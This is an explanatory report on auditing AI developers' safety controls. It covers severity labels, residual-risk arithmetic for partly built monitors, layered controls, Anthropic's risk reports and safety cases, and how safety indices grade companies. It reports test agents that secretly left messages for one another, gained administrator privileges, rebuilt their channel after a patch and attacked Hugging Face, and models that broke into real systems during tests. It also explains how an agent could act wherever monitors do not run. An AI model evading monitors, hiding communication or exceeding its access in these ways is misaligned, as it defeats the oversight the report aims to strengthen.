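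In 2005 the NRC explained that it used other grounds to judge the significance of findings in areas it couldn't relate to core damage or containment failure. The qualitative criteria in its guidance include whether a finding weakens safety margins or defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause an accident. An AI auditor could similarly count the working controls between an unmonitored agent and serious harm. This wouldn't produce a frequency, but it would rate the second company's gap as much more serious than the first's.

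The classes used in financial audits need a measure of loss, and the Illinois definition of a catastrophic risk could serve as a rough one. An auditor could call a gap a material weakness if there were a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would fail to prevent an incident of that size. But the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so many serious harms would fall below it, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records.

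Some of the PCAOB's other tests would need little adaptation. If an auditor finds a material error that the company's own controls would have missed, the PCAOB treats that as an indicator of a material weakness. Fraud by senior management is another indicator, whatever the amount. For an AI company, the equivalents might be a dangerous action in the logs that the monitor missed, or executives who knowingly overstated the monitor's coverage. Auditors could look for either without estimating probabilities.

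The ISO classes already apply in the AI industry. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, adds requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. But a certificate covers the management system, so even a clean one gives limited information about what a particular unmonitored agent could do.

Security reviews may be the easiest example to follow, because a monitor is software and reviewers can attack it to see what gets past. They still have to judge how serious the consequences of each flaw would be. Reviewers of WhatsApp could compare each flaw with Meta's stated privacy goals. If a company has never said what its monitor must prevent, reviewers have much less to compare flaws with.

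### Whether to use a severity label at all

The main argument for a label is that readers will judge severity with or without one. If they see only "90% of agents monitored", many will treat the missing 10% as a small problem at both companies. The auditor, who knows what the ten agents can do, is best placed to correct them. A label also helps a board decide what to fix first, and it can determine who is told about a gap and whether someone has to verify the repair. The financial classes serve most of these purposes without using percentages.

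Critics could reply that accountants can at least express a misstatement in money, whereas "high severity" at an AI company may rest largely on what one auditor can imagine going wrong. Because the word looks like a measurement, readers may compare "high" at one company with "medium" at another even if the auditors used different assumptions. Companies also have a reason to argue for a lower grade when the grade can delay a certificate or trigger an adverse opinion. European Accreditation has had to deal with a certifier that wrote its own, non-compliant definition of "major", and certifiers are not allowed to record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement".

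Labels for AI controls could also go out of date quickly. The weaknesses that METR's tester found in Anthropic's monitors would become more severe if a new model could exploit them as well as he did. A slow, careful process like the NRC's wouldn't solve this. The NRC aims to settle findings that may be above Green within 255 days, and an AI developer may replace the audited models in that time.

These objections are strong against numerical bands but weaker against a coarse label that comes with its reasons. An auditor could write "high: ten agents can copy unreleased models, nothing else would stop them, and this assumes the models in use in June". Another expert could dispute any part of that, and the company would know which change would lower the grade. Auditors in Illinois will have to make this kind of judgement anyway from 2028, because they will have to list a company's material deviations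 and so decide which deviations are material.

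## How much risk remains when a control is half built?

An auditor who rates a gap "high" has judged how much harm it could allow. A board deciding whether to keep running its agents also needs to know how much of that harm the finished part of the control already prevents. The implementation status is a poor guide to this, because a monitor on 80% of agents usually removes less than 80% of the risk and can remove almost none.

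### Why 80% coverage doesn't remove 80% of the risk

The monitor prevents harm only if the agent is connected to it, it flags the harmful action, and someone steps in before the damage happens. To find the share of harmful actions that the company stops, we multiply the three:

share stopped = coverage × detection × timely response

Suppose agents connected to the monitor commit 80% of all harmful actions, the monitor flags 70% of the harmful actions it sees, and staff respond in time to half of those flags. The company then stops 28% of harmful actions (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). Of every 100 harmful actions, 72 are not stopped: 20 come from unconnected agents, 24 pass the monitor without a flag, and 28 are flagged but not answered in time.

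Here is what the company would gain by perfecting one part and leaving the others alone:

| Change | Calculation | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 28% | 72% |
| Connect every agent | 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| Flag every harmful action | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Answer every flag in time | 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 | 56% | 44% |

Connecting the last agents would move the monitor from "partially" to "fully" implemented on a scale that counts agents, but it is the least useful of the three repairs. Answering every flag in time would double the monitor's effect, but the monitor would still be rated "partially" implemented. Raising any one factor by a quarter raises the effect by a quarter, so the weakest factor usually has the most room for improvement. If nobody reads the flags, the third factor is zero and the monitor has no effect.

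An auditor has to measure each factor using only the harmful actions that reach that stage. The average response time across all alerts could mislead, because most may be false alarms that staff close in seconds. METR and Redwood's review gives an estimate of 75% to 94% for part of OpenAI's agent traffic, but this is for the first factor only.

Residual risk depends on how many harmful actions agents attempt and how much damage each could do, so even a correct estimate of the share a control stops is not enough to determine it. If agents attempt ten a year, the monitor above lets through about seven. Suppose the company then fixes its response times, but new models double the attempts to 20. The monitor now stops 56% of them and about nine get through, so the residual risk has risen even though the control has improved.

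### When harm concentrates in the gap

So far, the 80% of agents with a monitor have also committed 80% of the harmful actions. There is no reason to expect this. If detection and response stay as they were, the company stops 35% of whatever the connected agents do:

| Share of harmful actions by connected agents | Share of all harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| 95% | 33% |
| 80% | 28% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
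| 20% | 7% |
| 0% | 0% |

The first row could describe a company that connected its most dangerous agents to the monitor first. The lower rows could arise because a careless team that skips the monitor may also hand out permissions too freely. They could also arise because an agent trying to avoid detection will act where the monitor doesn't run, if it can find out where that is. Raising coverage from 80% to 95% might then reduce the risk very little, because the agent could use any unmonitored route that remained.

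In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, controls were in place but failed. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in supposedly secure environments. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, agents in different environments had been leaving messages for one another since May without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI didn't learn that some had gained administrator privileges until their changes caused an outage on 4 July. It revoked the privileges and patched the system, and the agents lost their message board. Within days they had built another, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. An auditor visiting just after the patch could have truthfully recorded the repair as finished, even though it left other routes open.

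A search for past harm can have the same weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three break-ins to real systems, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts. When the company searched those in August, it found a fourth break-in. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

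A gap in a control does not always lead to harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on these chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A Russian-language article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), adds that about 50,000 vetted contractors used the affected platforms. Anthropic later used a model to scan the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A close reading of 62 found no clear malicious use.

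The contractors had passed checks, and most of them probably did not know the filters were off. The same gap on a public service could have been far more dangerous once people learned of it. Anthropic itself concluded that, given this discovery, other unknown problems were more likely.

### Two layers that fail together

Companies rarely rely on one control. Suppose the company improves its monitor until it stops 60% of harmful actions, and adds a permission system that would also stop 60% on its own. If the two fail independently, 40% of harmful actions get past the monitor and 40% of those get past the permission system, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% succeed. If every action that gets past the monitor also gets past the permission system, 40% succeed, the same as with the monitor alone.

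Most real pairs of systems probably fall somewhere between missing actions independently and missing the same ones. Suppose each system misses 40 of every 100 harmful actions, and 20 of the 100 come from agents that aren't on a list both systems use. Both systems miss those 20. Each also misses 20 of the other 80, or one in four. If these further misses are independent, five of the 80 get past both systems (80 × ¼ × ¼), so 25 of the 100 actions succeed.

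In all three cases, an auditor who tested each layer separately would find that it stopped 60% of attacks. The difference appears only when someone attacks both layers at once and counts what gets through. A company can also get below 16% by designing the second layer to catch what the first one misses. In principle, two layers that each miss 40% might have no misses in common.

The Russian article explains that a single internal flag, intended only for Anthropic's staff, switched off both the blocking and the logging in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Logging should have revealed that the filters were missing, but no monitoring system received the traffic, so Anthropic could find it only by going back to the raw transcripts. This may help to explain why the gap lasted eleven months.

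### Which controls help before they are complete

The benefit of an unfinished control depends mainly on whether harm can move to the unfinished part, and whether the control needs all its steps to work at all:

| Type of control | Benefit when half complete | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each case separately, and harm can't move | About half | Checking a random half of agents' code changes for honest mistakes |
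| Starts with the most dangerous systems | More than half | Monitoring the agents that can reach unreleased models |
| Looks for misconduct that has to be repeated | Often most of it | Random checks on an agent that needs many attempts to do serious damage |
| Blocks some of several usable routes | Little | Cutting internet access on half of the machines an agent can use |
| Needs every step to work | None | A shutdown procedure that nobody has the authority to start |

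Random checks can be effective even when they cover a small share of an agent's actions. If staff inspect a random 10% of the actions and recognise 70% of the bad ones they inspect, each bad action has a 7% chance of being detected. The chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, over ten bad actions and about 97% over 50.

If a monitor covers only 80 of 100 agents, the other 20 can misbehave repeatedly with no chance of setting it off. If it checks a sample of actions from every agent, repeated misbehaviour is more likely to be caught. A company that can examine only some actions may therefore do better to sample from every agent than to watch most agents closely and ignore the rest. Sampling is still a poor defence against an agent that needs to act only once, such as one that can copy a model in a single step.

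The same control can also belong in different rows for different threats. A monitor on half of the agents may prevent about half of the accidental deletions but hardly any deliberate theft, and a single percentage for "risk removed" would hide that difference.

### How Anthropic puts residual risk into words

Developers rarely publish this kind of arithmetic. The most detailed public attempt to describe the remaining risk is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the period up to 15 July. One of its subjects is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which roughly means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions and makes later disasters more likely. For example, it might secretly alter the results of safety research.

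Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from the company's models at that time very low but "not fully negligible". In an April 2026 update, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", but said it was higher than for earlier models and that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

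Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's detailed claims would still have led to a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. The new rating therefore reflects less trust in the argument and doesn't show that any particular control got worse.

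The argument has a similar structure to the monitor calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. For each type of misalignment, it multiplies three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of harm unmitigated

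Controls such as monitoring mostly affect the last factor. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" when it already knows about the misalignment or when the misalignment appears only in particular contexts. Part of its reasoning resembles the argument for random checks. A misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them would be in places Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic would detect at least one and could then limit the harm.

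Anthropic uses this chain only for reversible threats that arise from its own use of the models. It argues separately about irreversible ones, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, where catching the fiftieth attempt would be too late if the first had succeeded. Mowshowitz doubts the chain even for reversible threats. He points out that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, and that dangerous misbehaviour may not look different enough to prompt a response when it is detected.

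Readers could also interpret Anthropic's ratings very differently. It rates unknown misalignment that is severe and affects a model's behaviour broadly as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these to mean a 5% chance of occurring and 55% of the harm mitigated, and another might take them to mean 0.1% and 75%. Multiplying the chance by the unmitigated share gives 0.0225 for the first reader and 0.00025 for the second, a 90-fold difference. Neither result accounts for how large the harm would be, which Anthropic doesn't rate for this type of misalignment, according to the LessWrong post.

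The labels also don't show how far apart "very low" and "low" are. The risk could have doubled or grown a hundredfold. Anthropic explained "very low" in 2025 using another unmeasured term, saying that its models posed no "significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe, as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

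Anthropic could fairly reply that it has too few incidents to support numbers, a problem that a nuclear-style scale would also face. The ratings still show which way Anthropic thinks the risk has moved, and because it rates the factors separately, critics can say which one they dispute. But nobody could use the ratings to work out how much risk Anthropic would remove by extending its monitoring.

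### Safety cases

Anthropic's argument is close to a safety case, which is an argument from evidence about controls that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bowman and colleagues describe an "affirmative case" that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models. This case would have to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

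For the company with 100 agents, a safety case about the theft of unreleased models might make these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only 20 agents can reach the model storage | Permission records, and failed attempts by the other 80 to get in |
| The monitor covers all 20 | The list of running agents, compared with the monitor's logs |
| The monitor flags nearly all attempts to copy a model | Staged thefts |
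| Staff can stop a copy before it finishes | Timed drills, including at night |
| The remaining risk is below a limit that the board set in advance | Estimates of how often agents would try and what a theft would cost |

A monitor on only those 20 agents could support this case, although an auditor would grade it "partially implemented" against a policy that covers all 100. If the monitor covered 99 agents but the missing one could reach the storage, the case would fail. In a safety case, the company has to state what it is relying on the unfinished control to do.

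The last claim is the hardest to support. Staff can test the controls described in the first four, but the fifth requires an estimate of how often agents would attempt theft and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Without that limit, the company has shown only that it has reduced the risk.

Claims in a safety case can fail together, just as controls can. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If the models lack this ability, seeing no misconduct is good evidence that little is occurring. But if they have it, the reassuring results from alignment tests and monitoring could all be wrong. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would then fail.

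Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown, widespread misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If such misalignment exists, Anthropic's checks have already missed it, so they are probably less reliable than Anthropic thinks. The formula's estimate of the fraction of harm that Anthropic mitigates therefore has to assume that those checks have failed. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the word "somewhat" allows for some of this.

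Reviewers can accept a risk rating and still reject part of the argument for it. METR has done both in reviewing another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risks of AI automating research. METR did not think the February edition adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed with the August edition that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

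KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, for that second review, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. As in METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report, they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not the coverage of its monitoring. That is a serious limit, because a developer may not know about a gap in its own controls. When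 Anthropic published its February report, for example, the bioweapon filters were still off on the contractor platforms, and it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk.

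## How far do weights, averages and raters decide the grade?

A company's public grade usually combines judgements on dozens of practices. Whoever compiles it has to decide how much each practice counts, whether a strong one can make up for a weak one, and what to do when raters disagree. These choices can raise or lower a grade without any change in the company's controls.

### Four ways to combine the same six scores

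Suppose a rater scores six controls at each of two companies on a scale of 0 (missing), 1 (barely started), 2 (partly in place) and 3 (fully in place). Company A has no containment (limits on what its agents can reach), but its other five controls are fully in place. Company B has three controls fully in place, including containment, and three partly in place.

| Rule | A (five 3s, one 0) | B (three 3s, three 2s) | What the rule assumes |
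|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 2.50 | 2.50 | Any control can make up for any other |
| Average with containment counted twice | 2.14 | 2.57 | The same, but containment matters twice as much |
| Lowest score | 0 | 2 | Nothing makes up for the weakest control |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 2.45 | Strong controls make up for weak ones, but not for a missing one |

To get the geometric mean, the rater multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root. B's scores multiply to 216, which gives a mean of about 2.45. A's mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

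The two companies tie only under the simple average. If the rater doubles the weight of a control that is complete at A and partial at B, A leads 2.57 to 2.43. A rater who chose the weights after seeing the scores could therefore decide which company ranks higher.

The right rule for combining scores depends on how the controls work together. When parts multiply, as a monitor's coverage, detection and response do, a zero in any one makes the whole control ineffective, but the average can still be well above zero. An average is easier to defend for controls that prevent separate harms, because a weakness in one doesn't undo the others.

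The stricter rules also have odd effects. If A earned a 1 by running a small containment trial, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 2.50, slightly above B's. Under the lowest-score rule, B could let its three complete controls fall to 2 without lowering its grade.

A rater who wants to stop companies from trading away basic protections may still prefer to use the lowest score as the overall grade. In April 2025, Steven Adler argued in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* that making frontier AI safe enough requires minimum practices that "lift up the floor", and that we can't rely on a "race to the top" among companies. A softer version of the rule exempts unimportant controls. In Confident AI's *Governance Controls*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, a policy passes only if every control above "low" importance passes. A control with no data also blocks the pass, so a company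 can't pass by failing to collect evidence.

### How much "partly in place" is worth

In all these averages, a 2 counts as two-thirds of a 3, but the scale only ranks the grades. It places "partly in place" above "barely started" without defining how much better it is. Moving from 2 to 3 could prevent far more harm than moving from 0 to 1, or far less.

The choice of values can decide the ranking. If "fully in place" is worth 100 points and "missing" is worth 0, A averages 83. B averages 75 and loses if "partly in place" is worth 50 points, but averages 95 and wins if it is worth 90. The companies tie only if a partial control is worth two-thirds of a complete one, which happens to be the ratio between the numbers 2 and 3.

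Some raters space the steps unevenly. The scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a scoring sheet for companies' safety frameworks, include 0, 10, 25, 50 and 75%. A company that has barely started gets little credit, which seems sensible for a control that doesn't work until most of its parts are in place. But these values are also a judgement, and 20% would be as easy to defend as 10%.

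A rater can avoid deciding how much credit a partial control deserves by reporting counts instead of an average. "Five complete, one missing" also gives readers more information than an average of 2.50.

### Turning a score into a letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known letter grades for AI developers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. FLI averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

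The published letters fit a rule of rounding down: a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. This table also gives the letter each company would get for the nearest value, and its lowest grade in any domain:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
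| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Three companies fail under the published rule, which rounds down. One would fail if grades were rounded to the nearest letter, and six would fail if the lowest domain decided the grade. Rounding down is a normal way to use grade boundaries, but a headline about how many companies failed depends heavily on it.

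Letter grades also obscure differences within a band. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) accurately reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, but OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+ and Google DeepMind was 0.01 above the bottom of the C band. Z.ai scored slightly higher than Alibaba Cloud even though one of its six domain letters is worse and none is better. This is possible because an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

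An internal monitor counts for little in this total. One FLI indicator covers the controls that companies apply to their internal models, and it is one of four in the "existential safety" domain. If reviewers weighted those four equally, the indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall grade. A company that went from an F to an A on it would then gain about 0.17 points, usually less than the gap between one letter grade and the next. FLI sets no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thought monitoring was crucial could count it for more without readers knowing.

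### One month, three ratings

Three sets of scores from July 2025 show how differently the same companies can come out. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers graded overall safety practices. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives each company a percentage based on seven weighted categories. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) scores one part of companies' safety frameworks:

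| Company | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | 27% | 28% |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | 17% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | D (1.23) | 3% | 5% |
| Meta | D (1.06) | 5% | 33% |

Meta had the best score for identifying risks and the lowest index score of these five companies. Both scores can be fair, because a company can describe risks well in a document and still do little about them. Anthropic came first in both overall ratings, with a C+ in one and 27% in the other, though the C+ sounds like a modest pass and the 27% like a clear failure. Neither rating measures the share of risk that the company has removed.

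Different weights explain only some of the disagreement. AI Lab Watch gives 21% of the total to preventing "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, and 8% to sharing information about risk. Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI on the first and lower on the second. For OpenAI to overtake Google DeepMind, the weight on information sharing would have to rise to about 23%, with the other categories reduced in proportion. Giving all seven categories equal weight leaves the top three in the same order. The two ratings must therefore also differ in what they count or how strictly they judge it.

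Weights matter more when companies have opposite strengths. In the framework scores, Meta was best at identifying risks and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), at analysing them, but it was the worst at governance. FLI's scheme gives these three areas equal weight, along with a fourth, risk treatment. Here is the average of just the three areas if we change the weight of governance and split the rest equally between the other two:

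| Weight of governance | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 31% | 33% | Meta |
| 20% | 31% | 32% | 31% | OpenAI |
| One third | 34% | 33% | 28% | Anthropic |
| 50% | 38% | 34% | 25% | Anthropic |

All of these weights are defensible, and any of three companies can come first depending on which are used. A ranking based on these scores would partly reflect the rater's opinion about how much governance matters.

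The same thing happens within governance, where xAI beat OpenAI on decision-making by 40% to 28%. xAI scored higher on naming people responsible for each risk and on procedures for escalating incidents, but it got only 10% for having a way to decide whether to go ahead with a model, while OpenAI got 50%. The four criteria count equally. If the one on whether to go ahead counted for half and the other three split the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by 35% to 30%.

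### How much the raters agree

FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. If the reviewers agreed, the C probably reflects the evidence, but a wide spread would suggest that they had different standards or noticed different facts.

Not every reviewer graded every domain, so those who graded a domain had more influence on its score. Even if all seven had graded it, one reviewer raising a company's grade by a full letter would have added 1/7 of a point to the domain score and about 0.024 to the overall score. That would probably have been enough to give OpenAI its C+. FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that letting experts choose their own weights reduces consistency.

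AI Lab Watch's grades come from one researcher, whose standards may be more consistent than a panel's, but readers have no second opinion to compare them with.

AIQA Global (2026), a commercial rating firm, proposes that raters document their method and evidence well enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the conclusion. FLI's evidence is public, so an outsider could repeat the grading. But without the original reviewers' grades and weights, they couldn't tell whether a different result came from an error or from a different opinion about what matters.

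A simple test would be to have two people grade the same controls separately and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because raters who use one label for almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two auditors agree on 75 of 100 controls. If each uses "missing", "partial" and "complete" equally often, they would agree on about 33 by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.63. If each grades 80 controls "partial" and splits the rest evenly between the other two grades, they would agree on 66 by chance, and kappa falls to 0.26. Raters could therefore agree on most of a scorecard full of "partial" grades even if they can barely tell the controls apart.

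### Why raters drift towards "partial"

Raters are likely to disagree about grades in the middle of a scale because those grades cover so many different situations. If a control has six required parts, each either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and 62 of them have some parts but not all. Raters may agree on which parts are present and still disagree about how much credit that combination deserves.

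Two neighbouring grades can also both fit the same company. The security company Jetstream publishes a maturity scale on which level 2 means uneven adoption and inconsistent enforcement, while level 3 means the organisation has documented and communicated the practice. A company with an approved, well-publicised monitoring policy that some teams ignore matches both descriptions. One rater could look first at the policy and choose 3, while another could look first at the unmonitored agents and choose 2.

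"Partial" is also a safe choice for an unsure rater because, on a three-grade scale, it can be wrong by at most one grade, while "complete" or "missing" could be wrong by two. It may also be the easiest compromise if the auditor wants to write "missing" and the company argues for "complete".

Averaging can produce a middle grade that no reviewer chose. If one reviewer thinks a monitor works and another thinks it is useless, the average grade is halfway between theirs. Readers will probably think the monitor is half built, when the reviewers actually disagree about whether it works.

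Raters can resist this pull by grading separately before they talk and by writing down in advance what "partial" requires, as the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework does with its indicators. They could also use the label "reviewers disagree" so that nobody mistakes a dispute for a half-finished control.

### How companies might respond to the grade

If a grade matters to customers, investors or lawmakers, companies have reason to improve the grade itself, which may differ from improving safety.

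Publishing more is one of the easiest ways for a company to raise its grade, because FLI relies mainly on public information and says it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Information sharing is also one of the six domains in FLI's index, with indicators for signing voluntary codes and answering FLI's own survey. Raising that domain's grade from D to B would add 0.33 points to a company's overall score, about twice what we estimate it would gain by raising internal monitoring from F to A.

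Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey, and they took the top five places. This doesn't prove that answering raised their grades, because companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also found serious faults, such as gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities.

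Rewarding openness is partly deliberate, and it has benefits. Outsiders can criticise a published policy, and a company that breaks a public promise has more to explain.

Companies may also build whatever earns points with little effort. In July 2025 xAI got 57% for setting a risk tolerance, a limit on how much risk it will accept, and Anthropic got 7%. Much of the credit was for expressing the limit in numbers. A year later, FLI reported that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to decisions about release. A numerical limit is useful if it changes what the company does, but writing one down takes very little effort if the company doesn't have to act on it.

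A rater who judges companies by their own promises also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. FLI partly counters this by recommending measurable thresholds and criticising companies that weaken their commitments. But its averages can still hide a weakened commitment. Reviewers objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous limits. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from the C range to a B- between summer 2025 and summer 2026. Improvements elsewhere in its framework, such as a commitment to outside audits, may have outweighed the change to its pledge.

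### In defence of a simple grade

Simple grades are useful because hardly anyone will read the evidence behind them. The grading sheets in FLI's 2026 report take up about 85 pages. A letter grade lets a journalist, a customer or a legislator see that no company did well. None of the scoring rules above would change that conclusion for these nine companies.

Large differences also tend to remain when the method changes. Anthropic came first in both overall ratings in July 2025, and xAI's index score fell by almost half over the following year, from 1.23 to 0.65. Rounding or one lenient reviewer is unlikely to explain a fall that large, but differences of a few hundredths of a point are much less reliable.

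Grades can show change over time if raters keep the test roughly the same. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2025), no company got above a D for existential safety. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+. Between these editions, FLI kept 35 indicators and added two to its "current harms" domain, one for serious incidents and one for military use. The additions make the index more relevant but harder to compare with earlier editions. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B in summer 2025 to C in summer 2026, and the new indicators may explain some of the fall. A full letter in one domain changes the overall score by about 0.17 points, far more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+.

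Comparisons over longer periods are even weaker. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reports that the scorecard's first edition used 42 indicators and gave Anthropic 2.13. Changes to the test could explain some of Anthropic's later rise to 2.66.

The lack of fixed weights does have an advantage. An expert who discovers that nobody at a company has the authority to stop a dangerous release can give that fact great importance, while a formula would treat it as one criterion among many. FLI could keep that freedom and let readers check how much it affects the grades by publishing a numerical average for each domain and the range of the reviewers' grades, without naming who gave which.
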